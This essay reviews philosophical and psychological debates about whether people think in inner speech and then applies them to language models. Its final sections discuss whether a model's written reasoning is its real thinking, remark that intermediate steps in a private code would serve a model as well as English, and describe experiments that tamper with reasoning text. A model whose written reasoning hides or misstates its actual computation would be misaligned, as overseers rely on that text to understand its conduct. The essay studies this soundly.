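In 1996 the philosopher Peter Carruthers defended the idea that inner speech literally occurs in a natural language, and in 2002 he argued that thought itself takes place in inner speech. He now holds that beliefs, judgements and decisions are always unconscious, and that a silent sentence is only evidence of them. Someone who silently says "I left the oven on" infers that she believes it, much as a bystander would if she said it aloud. People can also use other clues in these inferences, such as noticing that they have been lingering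 over a box of cereal in a shop. Carruthers accepts that such inferences often go wrong, and he cites studies in which people were mistaken about their own beliefs and desires. He also stresses that people cannot discover by introspection what format their thoughts are in. A thought that seems to be in English might be in Mentalese, with an image of English sounds alongside it.

Critics object that this leaves people too far from their own minds. Johannes Roessler suggests that a person knows what she is thinking in the way she knows what she is doing, without having to overhear herself. Alex Byrne keeps the inference but makes it safer, with a rule that if your inner voice speaks about ovens, you should conclude that you are thinking about ovens. The conclusion will almost always be true, but it doesn't tell the woman whether she believes that the oven is on. Agustín Vicente and Fernando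 Martínez-Manrique raise a different problem. In "Jane's cup is full", the cup could be one that Jane owns or one she is just using, and it could be full of tea or of coins, so someone who had only the sentence would not know which thought it expressed. Like the ham sandwich, the example suggests that the thought is separate from the words, but it also suggests that people don't learn their thoughts from the words alone.

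José Luis Bermúdez gives words a larger role in thinking. He holds that a thought can become more precise while a person puts it into words, as when someone discovers what she dislikes about a plan by trying to say it. The finished sentence still expresses a thought that exists by then. According to *Bermúdez's view on inner speech* (Bernués and Jorba, 2025), he also holds that people need inner speech to think about their own thoughts, a step he calls intentional ascent. To ask whether "the oven is on" follows from "I can smell burning", a person has to hold both thoughts in mind, and on his account she does so by holding the sentences in mind.

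Bermúdez's position falls between treating inner speech as thinking and treating it as the expression of thinking. Jorba points out in *Do we know what we think before saying it to ourselves?* that if people have no access to a ready-made thought before they put it into words, perhaps no such thought exists. Bermúdez can say that a vague thought exists, but the more the words determine what the thought is, the less natural it is to say that they merely express it.

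The expression view has most trouble with thoughts that people seem unable to have until they learn the right symbols. Munroe (2023), in *What's So Special About Reasoning?*, argues that thoughts about exact numbers are like this. Without training, people can represent exact quantities up to three or four and estimate larger ones. The Pirahã and the Mundurukú, two peoples of the Amazon, speak languages with few or no number words, and they can't reliably do simple sums or remember exactly how many things were in a group. Their lives differ from those of city dwellers in many other ways, so the missing words might not be the cause. But some deaf people who grow up without a conventional sign language and communicate in their own gestures also fail to represent groups of more than three accurately, even though they live among people who count and use money.

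A defender of Mentalese could reply that number words only teach people concepts, which they can then use without the words. Munroe's evidence against this includes bilinguals, who do arithmetic faster and more reliably in the language they learned it in, though they may just have memorised their multiplication tables as strings of words. He also cites an expert in mental abacus, who calculated by picturing an abacus and moving its beads. After a stroke she said, "I lost my abacus in the brain", but she could still calculate with Japanese number words. As she recovered, brain scans showed that her calculations relied less on language areas and more on areas that handle visual space. Her ability to switch between two sets of learned symbols suggests that exact arithmetic needs symbols, but not that the symbols must be words. Munroe himself treats number as an extreme case and does not claim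 that all conceptual thought is inner speech.

### Sounds, meanings or both

Jackendoff's claim about consciousness is part of a wider dispute over what inner speech represents. When the woman silently says "oven", her inner speech might represent a sound, a kitchen appliance or both. This matters for the other views, because a silent sentence that represented only sounds could hardly be a thought about an oven.

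People can use inner speech to check rhymes, which is one reason to think that it represents sounds. The endings of "blood" and "mud" are spelled differently, but anyone who says the words silently can tell that they rhyme. Langland-Hassan, in *Are there Words in My Head?*, doubts whether people produce words at all when they talk silently, because they are aware of their inner speech in much the same way as they are aware of words they hear. An image of a spoken word may not be a word, just as an imagined swim is not a swim. Munroe answers that something counts as an instance of a word, whatever it is made of, if the person's knowledge of that word guided its production.

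Langland-Hassan also questions how one mental state could represent both a word's sound and its meaning, since only convention links them. The French "chat," for example, means the same as "cat" but sounds different. He suggests that an ordinary episode of inner speech consists of two or more states that occur at about the same time, and that there are good reasons to reserve the name "inner speech" for the one that represents sounds.

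Christopher Gauker thinks that inner speech consists of words that occur in the brain with meanings but no sounds. In his view, the voice that people seem to hear is a separate image that misrepresents those words as having sounds. Bermúdez agrees that inner speech represents only meanings, but he thinks it has a voice-like quality, which a person could use to judge rhymes even if that quality did not represent anything.

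Carruthers believes that inner speech carries both sound and meaning. On his account, the brain generates an image of the sound, interprets it much as it would interpret another person's speech, and binds the meaning to the sound in a single mental file. He compares this to the way vision binds the colour and shape of an object. The meaning in the file is in Mentalese, and English contributes only the sound. So someone can think that inner speech has meaning and still deny that people think in English.

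Vicente and Martínez-Manrique also accept both, but they think that the representations of sound and meaning are separate and that one can occur without the other. They use this to explain unsymbolized thinking, the reported experience of thinking something definite without words or images. The psychologists Russell Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey collected such reports with the beeper method. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique propose that the people reporting this had begun to say something silently and stopped when they had only the message. If so, some wordless thinking is the beginning of inner speech, and the message was there before the words, as Levelt's model predicts.

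### Words as aids to thinking

Even philosophers who deny that people think in words usually accept that words help them think. Jackendoff says the sound of a sentence gives people a conscious "handle" on a thought, so they can recall it, question it or compare it with another. He thinks people could not have finance, organised religion or the rules of games without this support.

Andy Clark similarly sees sentences as tools. A memory of a burnt dinner comes with smells and a particular kitchen. The sentence "I leave things on when I'm tired" omits those details, so the person can more easily doubt it, test it against other evenings or apply it to the iron. Clark calls such sentences "context resistant" and thinks they make people better judges of their own reasoning. According to Munroe, several reviews of brain-imaging studies found that language areas are the brain areas most likely to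 become more active when people deal with abstract concepts such as justice. This fits Clark's view, but people might also activate those areas by silently naming a concept they had already grasped without the name.

In the 2000s Carruthers gave language a larger role. He proposed that if the mind has specialised systems that work separately, such as one for places and another for faces, sentences can combine their results, because grammar lets a speaker join words for almost anything. "The man by the bakery is the one who shouted at Tom" joins a place, a face and an event, and once a person has said it silently, all the systems can work on the combination. Levelt's model creates a difficulty for this idea. If a complete message comes before the words, the man, the bakery and the shouting are already joined before the sentence begins, whereas Carruthers's idea requires at least some of the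 joining to happen as the sentence is produced.

Of the ways inner speech helps thinking, psychologists have most studied its role in working memory, the capacity to keep information available for a short time while using it. Alan Baddeley's theory of working memory includes a phonological loop, in which a person silently repeats a few words or numbers for as long as she needs them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers began to understand inner speech as the working of this loop after Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed the theory in 1974.

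Munroe's argument about mental arithmetic, introduced earlier with the example 47 × 36, relies on this loop. Someone working out 78 × 8 in her head might start with 8 × 8 = 64, which means she has to carry the six. She repeats "six" to herself while she works out that 8 × 7 is 56, then adds the six to get 62 and answers 624. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Munroe's argument about such cases as follows.

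1. She needs the six later, so she has to keep it in working memory while she does another multiplication.
2. On Baddeley's theory, working memory stores only sensory material, so she keeps just the sound of the word "six".
3. She can't add a sound to 56. When she needs the number, she has to interpret the sound as the word for six.
4. Her reasoning depends on that interpretation, and so it depends on the silent word.

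Munroe does not conclude from this that the repeated word is part of the reasoning. It might be more like the small 6 that a schoolchild writes above the next column. The child needs it to finish the sum, but most people would say that she does the arithmetic when she reads the digit and adds it.

This argument relies mostly on Baddeley's theory, which also allows for other kinds of storage. Lobina lists a visual scratchpad, an "episodic buffer" and a central unit that manages the rest, and he doubts that inner speech matters much even to the phonological loop. Someone doing the sum could picture the small 6 in its place or hold up six fingers. She would still have to interpret what she saw, so Munroe is probably right that some symbol is essential if working memory stores only sensory material. But she could do the sum without the silent word, and if one of the other stores can hold meanings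 directly, she would not need to interpret a symbol either.

### Words as steps in thinking

Keith Frankish's best-known case for counting inner speech as thinking uses the example of a person invited to a party with colleagues. The person asks himself, "What will it be like?" The question triggers automatic processes that recall earlier parties and predict that an annoying colleague, Henry, is likely to come. He then silently says, "Henry will probably be there." This triggers another automatic process, which weighs the effort of putting up with Henry and produces "I can't face that; I won't go." The sentences break a large question into smaller ones that automatic processes can handle. Frankish holds that they are critical to the decision and are therefore parts of the thinking.

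Daniel Dennett had described something similar in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He imagined early humans who habitually asked each other for information aloud. One day, one of them asked a question while alone, and hearing it led him to the answer. The part of his brain that needed the information had no good direct connection to the part that had it, so the question had to go out through his mouth and back in through his ears. Dennett called this self-stimulation. He told the story to show how such a habit could arise, and it isn't evidence that it arose that way.

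Lobina thinks that accounts like Frankish's over-intellectualise inner speech. He suspects they appeal to academics because academics spend so much time putting their thoughts into words for other people. He also argues that the thought comes before the words. Someone who sees a pedestrian stepping into too small a gap between two cars has recognised the danger before speaking. They will probably shout "Watch out!" without voicing the thought that the gap is too small.

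Lobina supports this with an experiment devised by Sangeet Khemlani and Philip Johnson-Laird. People had to rearrange the coaches of a train using a side track, for example from the order A-B-C-D-E-F to C-A-B-D-F-E. Most acted as if they were following a plan that broke the job into smaller ones. Afterwards, hardly any could describe the strategy that their moves suggested, and they didn't think they had laid it out in inner speech. If their reports are right, people can divide a problem into parts without silently asking themselves questions. But they could see and move the coaches, which they couldn't do when thinking about an evening with Henry, and Frankish's argument only requires that some decisions work the way he describes.

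Lobina's point about order is more damaging for one sentence in the party example, "Henry will probably be there." Automatic processes had already predicted Henry's presence, so the sentence seems to report a result the person already had. Frankish could grant this and still say the sentence mattered because of what it prompted next. A supporter of the expression view would answer that the prediction could have prompted the same thing without words. The example can't settle the disagreement because Frankish made it up to illustrate his view.

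Frankish treats the questions a person silently asks herself as deliberate and the answers as automatic, which makes reasoning only partly something she does. Frankfort (2024), in *Inner speech and the nature of conscious thought*, replies that she says both the questions and the answers in order to reach a decision, so both are things she does. He admits that answers seem to arrive by themselves, or fail to, as when someone can't choose from a menu and asks her friends what they are having. He attributes this to the exploratory nature of reasoning. On his view, no finished thought exists in a person's head before she says it, silently or aloud, and saying it helps determine what the thought is. This applies only to thinking that involves language, and Frankfort spends a chapter on reports of unsymbolized thinking, which he calls "an inconvenient fact".

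Gauker and Nikola Kompa make broader claims. Gauker holds that all conceptual thought takes place in inner speech, by which he means soundless words in the brain. He rejects the view, which he traces to the philosopher John Locke, that speech is the outward sign of thoughts that are already complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that few philosophers accept his account of inner speech, perhaps because most think inner speech is something like hearing a voice. Since Gauker's inner speech has no sound, people couldn't confirm his theory by noticing that they talk to themselves a lot.

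Kompa counts as inner speech any inner episode that substantially engages the system for producing speech, whether or not the person is aware of it. She rejects Mentalese and holds that a thought can get meaning and grammatical structure only from the speech system. On this view, every thought with both features is inner speech. The conclusion depends heavily on her definition of inner speech. Someone who defines it as the voice in the head could accept the rest of her argument and conclude only that thinking and speaking share some machinery. Fodor would deny that the speech system is the only source of grammatical structure.

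People silently say many things that they don't believe. Munroe (2023), in *Thinking through talking to yourself*, proposes that a silent sentence works as a judgement when the person experiences it with enough certainty to accept it. It then ends the inquiry and leads to action, as judgements do. He calls the cue for accepting it a feeling of rightness, a term from psychology. For example, someone trying to remember the capital of Australia might silently say "Sydney" and feel unsure, then say "Canberra" and feel that this is right, so she stops searching and gives her answer.

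A supporter of the expression view would ask where this feeling comes from. Perhaps an unconscious process had already settled on Canberra and then produced both the word and the feeling, in which case the silent word expressed an earlier judgement. Munroe could reply that nothing earlier had ended the search. Researchers might be able to test this by weakening the feeling without affecting the person's knowledge. If she then went on searching, the earlier process had not functioned as a judgement.

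### Essential to thinking, or part of it?

Frankish infers that silent sentences are part of thinking because they are critical to it, and Kompa argues similarly. The inference is invalid as it stands, because something can be critical to thinking without being part of it. Blood flow to the brain is critical to deciding about a party, but nobody would call it part of the decision. The same can be true of words. Suppose a friend phones the invited man and asks, "What will it be like?", and this reminds him of Henry. The friend's question may matter as much to the outcome as a silent one would have, but few people would call it part of the man's thinking.

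An activity can also be part of someone's thinking even if she didn't need it. Someone who adds up a bill a second time to be safe is thinking, even if her first total was correct. So Lobina's observation that people can have thoughts without putting them into words doesn't refute the constitution view. Similarly, experiments that stop people from talking to themselves can show whether they need inner speech for a task, but not, on their own, whether it is part of their thinking.

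Munroe's discussion of the abacus suggests a better test. Someone who multiplies 15 by 6 on a Japanese abacus works out 30 and 60 and then adds them by moving the beads. Moving the beads according to the rules is how she does the addition, and it gives her good reason to believe that the answer is 90. Munroe compares her with someone who pictures the same beads and moves them in imagination. The two go through the same steps and tend to make the same kinds of mistakes. If the imagined beads are part of how one person reaches the belief, Munroe argues, the real beads are part of how the other does. He doesn't claim that the real beads are thoughts, and he reserves the word "reasoning" for what happens in the mind, but he says that people can update their beliefs by a process that extends outside it. An opponent would say that the beads only supply evidence, and that the abacus user's own thinking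 starts when she sees them.

Munroe's idea gives a rough test. A silent sentence is part of someone's thinking if she produces it while trying to work something out and then uses it, according to its meaning, as a reason for the next step. The blood supply and the friend's question both fail this test. "Henry will probably be there" passes if the man stays at home because of it. "What will it be like?" is harder to place, since a question directs his thinking without giving him a reason for anything. The repeated "six" fails while it is only a sound, but the woman's later thought that she must add six to 56 may well pass. So one stretch of inner speech can contain both steps in thinking and aids to it. Jackendoff would still deny that any of the silent words are steps. In his view, the man uses an unconscious meaning throughout, and the silent sentence only makes him aware of it.

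### What each view would require of a language model

The expression view would require a language model to reach a step in its activations before writing it, so that the text only states the result. The record reading describes reasoning text this way. On the facilitation view, the thinking would happen inside the forward passes, and the written tokens would help later passes by storing a result or directing them to part of the problem. If Munroe's argument about the repeated "six" carried over, a later pass would also have to work out again what a written number stood for. The constitution view comes closest to the thought reading. It would require later passes to use a written sentence according to its ordinary meaning, as a reason for what comes next. In Frankfort's stronger version, the activations would also contain no finished form of the thought before the model wrote it. For a written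 sentence to be a judgement in Munroe's sense, the network would also need something with the same function as the feeling of rightness, so that it treated "Canberra" as its answer and "Sydney" as a guess.

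## What happens when people cannot, or do not, talk to themselves?

Philosophers who disagree about inner speech mostly argue from imagined cases, such as the man deciding whether to go to the party. Psychologists can make inner speech difficult and test what people can still do. They can also study people who have had a stroke, which sometimes takes away far more of a person's language than an experiment could. Some adults say they rarely or never talk to themselves, so researchers can compare them with people who do it all day.

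### Keeping the speech system busy

Someone who is silently repeating a phone number will find it much harder to remember if she has to say the days of the week aloud at the same time. In Baddeley's phonological loop, the sound of a word fades within a second or two unless the person refreshes it by planning to say the word without saying it. Her speech system can't easily plan "seven" while it is planning "Tuesday". Psychologists call having people say irrelevant words aloud articulatory suppression. Shadowing is a more demanding form of verbal interference, in which people repeat a recording word by word as they listen, which also occupies their comprehension.

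Doing two things at once makes most tasks harder, whether or not words are involved, so careful experimenters add a condition in which the second task is wordless. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report that articulatory suppression (repeating words aloud) disrupts memory for words, while tapping out spatial patterns disrupts only visual and spatial memory. If talking disrupts a task and tapping doesn't, the task probably uses words.

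This reasoning works only if the talking and the tapping are equally demanding. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* (2013) describes a case where they weren't. A false-belief test checks whether someone understands that another person believes something untrue, for instance that a sandwich is still where he left it. An early study seemed to show that verbal interference impairs performance on such a test and wordless interference does not. When other researchers matched the two distractors better for difficulty, both impaired performance by similar amounts. Experimenters also differ in what they have people say, and *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to choose a suitable version of the task.

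Interference may also fail to disrupt some inner speech. On Fernyhough's account, condensed inner speech has lost most of its sound, so a person might continue it while her mouth is busy. People who can still do a task under suppression may still be using condensed inner speech.

### Where did we hide the keys?

One verbal interference experiment bears directly on Carruthers's earlier proposal that sentences combine the results of separate mental systems. It builds on the finding that rats and toddlers who lose their bearings in a rectangular room use its shape to work out where something is hidden, and ignore the colour of the walls. Shape alone can't distinguish diagonally opposite corners, because both have the long wall on the same side. Adults also use colour, such as a single blue wall, to tell these corners apart.

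Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, tested whether adults need words to combine the shape of a room with the colour of a wall when finding a hidden object. Each of 16 students stood in a white room measuring 1.9 by 1.2 metres, with blue fabric over one short wall. An experimenter hid a ring of keys in a corner, and the student turned round at least ten times with eyes closed and then pointed to where the keys were. The students were highly accurate when this was their only task. When they also had to shadow a recording of newspaper articles, repeating the words aloud as they heard them, they pointed to the correct corner and the opposite one about equally often, as they did when the room was entirely white. Another 16 students also confused the two corners while shadowing in a larger room, even though the experimenter had tapped on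 the blue wall until they looked at it.

The shadowing students had evidently seen the wall, since several said they had tried to use it and couldn't. In another experiment, the researchers hid a sticker behind either the blue or the white wall, then carried both walls out of the room. Twelve shadowing students had only to remember a colour, and nearly all chose the right wall. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues concluded that people can register shape and colour without words but need language to combine them into something like "left of the blue wall".

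For comparison, 16 students clapped along to a changing rhythm. They mostly found the right corner, though less often than when they had no second task. To check that clapping was as demanding as shadowing, Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues had other students search for a letter on a screen while shadowing speech or copying a rhythm. Copying the rhythm slowed their search at least as much as shadowing did. But only five students did each version, so the check could easily have missed a difference.

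Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues had told the students in their first experiment only that they would see something happen and should try to notice it. Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe suspected that these instructions had contributed to the result. In *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms* (2005), they repeated the experiment with 19 students and found a weaker effect. Shadowing made the students worse at using the blue wall, but they still used it more than chance would predict. Another 19 students were told beforehand that they would have to find a hidden object, and had a practice trial. Shadowing did not significantly impair their performance. Because these students got both clearer instructions and practice, we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped.

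The same study tested a mostly spatial distraction, in which sixteen students pictured a block letter such as F or N and went round its corners in their minds, saying "yes" or "no" according to where each corner lay. They were worse at finding the keys than the students who shadowed speech. *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?* (2008), a fuller set of experiments by Ratliff and Newcombe, confirmed that a spatial task interferes at least as much as shadowing, and found that neither task interfered in a larger room. *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation* reports that shadowing disrupted people only when the instructions were unclear and there was irrelevant visual information to distract them.

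Animals pose a more basic problem for the claim that only language can join colour to shape. Ratliff and Newcombe cite experiments in which chickens, pigeons, fish and monkeys combined the two. Defenders of the claim replied that animals in such studies usually get a lot of training. But toddlers use a coloured wall to reorient without such training if the room is four times as large. Carruthers had relied on the reorientation studies as his main direct evidence. *The spatial reorientation data do not support the thesis*, a reply to him, argues that they provide "no reason whatsoever" to accept his view.

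One case still counts in favour of language. Hyde et al. (2010) studied a deaf 13-year-old who had received little language of any kind since late infancy. The child knew number words and could do basic sums, but had trouble with spatial terms. When finding things, the child could use the shape of a space or a landmark, but did very poorly when the task required both. Growing up with so little language affects much besides vocabulary, so a single case can't show that the missing words caused the difficulty. Taken with the students' results, it suggests that a phrase such as "left of the blue wall" is a good way to remember a location, especially for someone who doesn't know what she will be asked, but that people often have other ways.

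### Which tasks suffer

The reorientation studies are a small part of the literature. Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan (2022), in *Verbal interference paradigms*, reviewed 101 studies that combined verbal interference with at least one control task. They found good evidence that words help people remember or sort things that have ready names, direct themselves (for example, by keeping track of which of two rules applies next), and hold intermediate results in mental arithmetic. They found weaker evidence that words help people understand other people's beliefs, combine information from different senses or systems, or reason about visual detail that is hard to name.

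Verbal interference can impair one kind of sorting and leave another intact. Lupyan (2009) had healthy adults pick the odd one out of a group of objects while under verbal interference. They got worse at grouping things by a single perceptual feature, such as colour, but not at grouping things that go together in a situation, as Wallis's peasant did when he put the log with the tools. People with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, show the same pattern, but a visual and spatial distraction did not produce it. A name like "red" may help a person attend to one feature and ignore the rest, as we would expect from Clark's account of sentences as tools.

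Fernyhough and Borghi cite a study in which verbal interference affected cyclists more than a visual and spatial distraction did, which suggests that people talk themselves through physical effort. People can still cycle without inner speech. Mental arithmetic seems to rely on it more, because people who can't use silent words partway through a sum may forget a carried digit. But even then, they usually get worse at the sum rather than losing the ability to do it.

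### Reasoning after a stroke

Severe aphasia can last for years and affect understanding as well as speech, whereas interference lasts for minutes and blocks only part of the language system. *Agrammatic but Numerate* (Varley et al., 2005) reports tests of three men with extensive damage to the language areas of the left side of the brain. Their grammar was so impaired that they struggled with sentences whose meaning depends on word order, but they could do basic arithmetic, including problems with brackets, where order also matters. They had some difficulty with spoken and written number words, so they were probably not reciting the sums silently.

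This is close to the reverse of what happened to Munroe's abacus expert, who could no longer imagine the beads after a stroke and used number words instead. People can evidently still do exact arithmetic after losing one set of symbols if they have another, and these men still had written digits. But they had learned arithmetic decades earlier, when their language was intact. Their cases are strong evidence that an adult can calculate without grammar, but much weaker evidence that a child could learn to.

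Aphasia doesn't always remove inner speech. Sharon Geva and colleagues reported in 2011 that some people whose spoken language was badly damaged by a stroke could still judge silently whether words rhymed. A patient who can't say "the kettle is on" may still be able to think it in words, so the most important cases for studying thought without inner speech are patients who have also lost the ability to understand language.

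In *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather Than Thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson point out that some people with severe aphasia can solve logic problems, work out causes and understand what other people believe. Some people with serious intellectual disabilities, on the other hand, have fluent language. If thinking took place in language, people should not be severely impaired in one and still do well in the other.

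Fedorenko and her co-authors draw their second line of evidence from brain imaging. Researchers find each volunteer's language network by comparing brain activity during the reading of sentences with activity during the reading of lists of made-up words. The areas that respond more to sentences respond little when the same volunteer does arithmetic, solves logic problems or holds things in working memory. Fedorenko and her co-authors also argue that languages have the features expected of an efficient code for communication. For example, common words tend to be short, and speakers tend to put words that depend on each other close together. They accept that language transformed human life, but think it did so mainly by letting people pass on what they know.

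The argument from efficient design is the least relevant to inner speech. Even if language evolved entirely for communication, people could have started using it to think later, as Vygotsky thought every child does.

The imaging evidence depends on where researchers draw the boundaries of the language network. In *Language Is Widely Distributed Throughout the Brain* (2025), Linda Drijvers, Steven Small and Jeremy Skipper replied to a related review by Fedorenko and others, arguing that language involves areas well beyond that network. If they are right, a quiet network doesn't show that a person isn't using language. Fedorenko's group also leaves the areas that control speech movements out of the network. Someone silently repeating "six" may be using mainly those areas, so the scans are better evidence against thinking in sentences than against using a silent word as a reminder. Lupyan's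 sorting experiment points the opposite way from the scans, and he takes it as support for the claim that language has a causal role in tasks that seem wordless.

### How often do people talk to themselves?

Questionnaires lead people to generalise about their own minds, and people may answer according to the kind of mind they believe they have. In Hurlburt's beeper method, people report only what they were experiencing just before each random beep. They make brief notes, go through them later in a detailed interview, and get better at this with practice. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough mention a worry that the interviews may shape the experiences people report.

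In *The Phenomena of Inner Experience*, Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) collected ten moments of inner experience from each of 30 students. Inner speech was present in about 26% of the moments, unsymbolized thinking in about 22%, and seeing something in the mind's eye in 34%. A single moment could contain more than one of these. Some students reported no inner speech, and the highest rate for any student was 75%.

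If these figures are even roughly right, most waking moments contain no inner speech that people notice, so thinking can't all take place in a voice in the head. The figures are weaker evidence against Gauker's theory, because the words he has in mind are soundless, and a person might report them as unsymbolized thinking. But if so, few beeper reports could ever count against his theory.

Ten sampled moments are too few to show that a particular student never talks to herself. Someone who uses inner speech a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of not using it in any of the ten, so among 30 such people we would expect one or two to show none.

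The same difficulty arises in the debate about people who say they have no inner voice. *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) proposed the name anendophasia for a lack of inner speech, and compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse on a test of verbal working memory and found it harder to judge whether words rhymed. The groups did equally well at switching quickly between tasks and at telling apart very similar figures, although earlier work had suggested that words play a role in both. According to the University of Copenhagen (2024), where Nedergaard works, some participants tapped a different finger for each task when switching. The tapping might serve the same purpose as silently saying "now add" does for other people.

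The low group did worse on the two tasks that are about the sounds of words, as one would expect of people who rarely hear words in their heads. Their equal scores on the other tasks are more informative, because they suggest that people who don't use inner speech use something else instead. But the study can't show that the low group lacked inner speech throughout, and it didn't assign people to the groups at random. Poor memory for sounds might be a cause of talking to oneself less, rather than a result.

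Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts the differences between the groups but calls the conclusion that some people have no inner speech at all "unfounded". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, such people probably exist, but current methods probably can't identify them. Nedergaard and Lupyan do not require inner speech to have all the sound and articulation of talking aloud, so by their own standard someone with very condensed inner speech still has inner speech, although she might well report on a questionnaire that she has no inner voice.

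Hurlburt joined the exchange in 2026 with *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*. Both sides had cited findings from his beeper method, and he thinks they failed to separate two questions. Validity is whether a measure behaves as it should in theory, for instance by predicting rhyme scores. Fidelity is whether a description is true to the person's experience. He argues that having no inner speech is a fact about experience, not a theoretical construct. If so, rhyme scores are the wrong evidence for whether anyone has anendophasia, and the way to find out is to examine individual people's experience very carefully.

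### Helpful without being indispensable

Inner speech helps with most of the tasks researchers have tested, but people can manage those tasks without it. The benefit is clearest when a task is about words or requires keeping a nameable thing in mind. The evidence that people can do without inner speech is strongest for adults who already know how to do the task. It is weaker evidence that they could have learned the task without inner speech.

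Fodor would welcome this result, but it doesn't refute the view that some thoughts are episodes of inner speech, since a silent sentence can be part of someone's thinking even if she could have managed without it. If a student finds the keys by picturing the room while shadowing, that leaves open whether silently saying "left of the blue wall" would have been a thought on another day. The evidence does threaten the claim that all conceptual thought takes place in inner speech. Someone who holds that claim has to say that the men in Varley's study weren't thinking conceptually when they worked out a sum with brackets, or that they still had a kind of inner speech that none of the language tests could detect.

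The results also don't carry over to language models, because people have other resources when they can't use words. A woman who can't silently repeat "six" has other ways of remembering it, and she can take as long as she likes over the sum. A model that is stopped from writing loses the extra forward passes along with the words. It might therefore depend on its text far more than people depend on inner speech, at least for problems too long for a single forward pass.

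A language model might depend less on written reasoning than a person does on inner speech, since a large network may be able to do in one pass what takes a person several silent steps. The nearest counterpart to Varley's stroke patients is perhaps the small model that learned multiplication with written steps and kept the skill after Deng and colleagues trained the steps away. But that model had time during training to replace the steps gradually, and a stroke gives a patient no such time.

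Experiments on models are cleaner in one respect than experiments on people, because an experimenter can delete a model's reasoning text without adding another task. To stop a person from talking to herself, the experimenter has to give her something else to do, and much of the dispute over the blue wall experiments is about the effects of that extra task.

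## Does a model think in the text it writes?

Deleting a model's reasoning text removes forward passes, and there is a mathematical reason why this should do much more harm on some problems than on others. Each forward pass goes through the network's layers once, in a fixed order, and each layer works on the output of the one before. One open reasoning model from DeepSeek has 48 layers. A layer can do many computations at once, but none of them can use another's result. If a problem needs a long series of steps, each using the result of the previous one, a single pass runs out of layers.

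Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps the cups two at a time, calling out each swap. A person follows the ball by updating its position after each swap. A model that has to name the final cup right after reading a list of thousands of swaps can't work through them one by one, so it needs a shortcut that handles many swaps at once. If it can write first, it can record the ball's position after every swap, so that each pass has only one swap to handle.

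### What written steps add in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps in general for transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They asked what a transformer of fixed size can compute as its input gets longer. Earlier work had shown that without written steps it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is. The cups lie outside this class if a standard but unproven conjecture is true. They are an example of a finite-state machine, a device that tracks which of a fixed number of states it is in, such as which cup has the ball.

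| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Perhaps slightly more, but still not whether a map of one-way streets has a route from A to B |
| About n | The cups, and every other problem that a finite-state machine can solve |
| Any fixed power of n (n², n³ and so on) | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n |

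The abilities in the last two rows come from one construction. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape one step at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can imitate t steps of such a machine by writing t tokens. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) outlines how proofs of this kind work. The tokens record what the machine did at each step, including which way it moved along the tape. A later pass adds up the moves to find where the machine is now, retrieves what it last wrote there, and works out the next step. In this construction, later passes compute with the tokens, using each one for what it stands for.

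The limits apply to trained models more securely than the abilities do. If the conjectures hold, no amount of training could give a transformer a method for cup lists of every length unless it writes out steps. The abilities belong to networks that Merrill and Sabharwal designed by hand, with idealised arithmetic and a slightly altered layout, and training may never produce anything like them. The limits concern inputs that grow without end, though, so a large model might well handle a list of thirty swaps in one pass. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, that written steps let a network with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need more layers as they got longer.

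So on a long enough series of dependent steps, a model either writes intermediate results or fails. Psychologists have not found that people depend so strictly on inner speech. The model's dependence on writing is the best argument that the text is thought, because it makes the text a working part of how the model reaches its answer. But intermediate results written in a private code would work just as well as results written in English. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* quoted Merrill as saying, "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense."

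### The loop at work on 47 × 36

Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model must write anything down to compute 47 × 36. The calculation is still useful for comparing the model's loop with accounts of inner speech. In Frankish's cycle, a silent sentence prompts automatic processes, and the person puts the result into another silent sentence, which prompts more processes. When a model writes "47 × 6 =", the next pass produces 282, and the model has a new line to continue from. The half-written line works like the party guest's question, and the forward pass works like the quick process that answers it.

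The same kind of forward pass produces "47 × 6 =" and "282", so the model has no equivalent of Frankish's division between deliberate questions and automatic answers. In this respect the model is closer to Frankfort's account, which drops that division.

Munroe's argument about the carried six seems to transfer even more directly. The woman keeps only the sound of the word and has to interpret it again as a number. A forward pass receives 282 as one or more tokens, which the network's layers have to turn into something they can use in an addition. But his argument depended on a memory that stores only sounds, whereas the model keeps activations as well as text. The pass that produced 282 had worked out the product before the figure was written, and later passes can draw on both that pass's activations and the figure. Experiments would have to determine whether they interpret the written 282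 or use the earlier result.

### Tampering with the text

In 2023, soon after models began writing out reasoning steps, Tamera Lanham and colleagues stopped models partway through their reasoning and made them answer at once. They also put errors into the steps. Other researchers have since used both methods. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues combined them to score individual steps in eleven open models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters.

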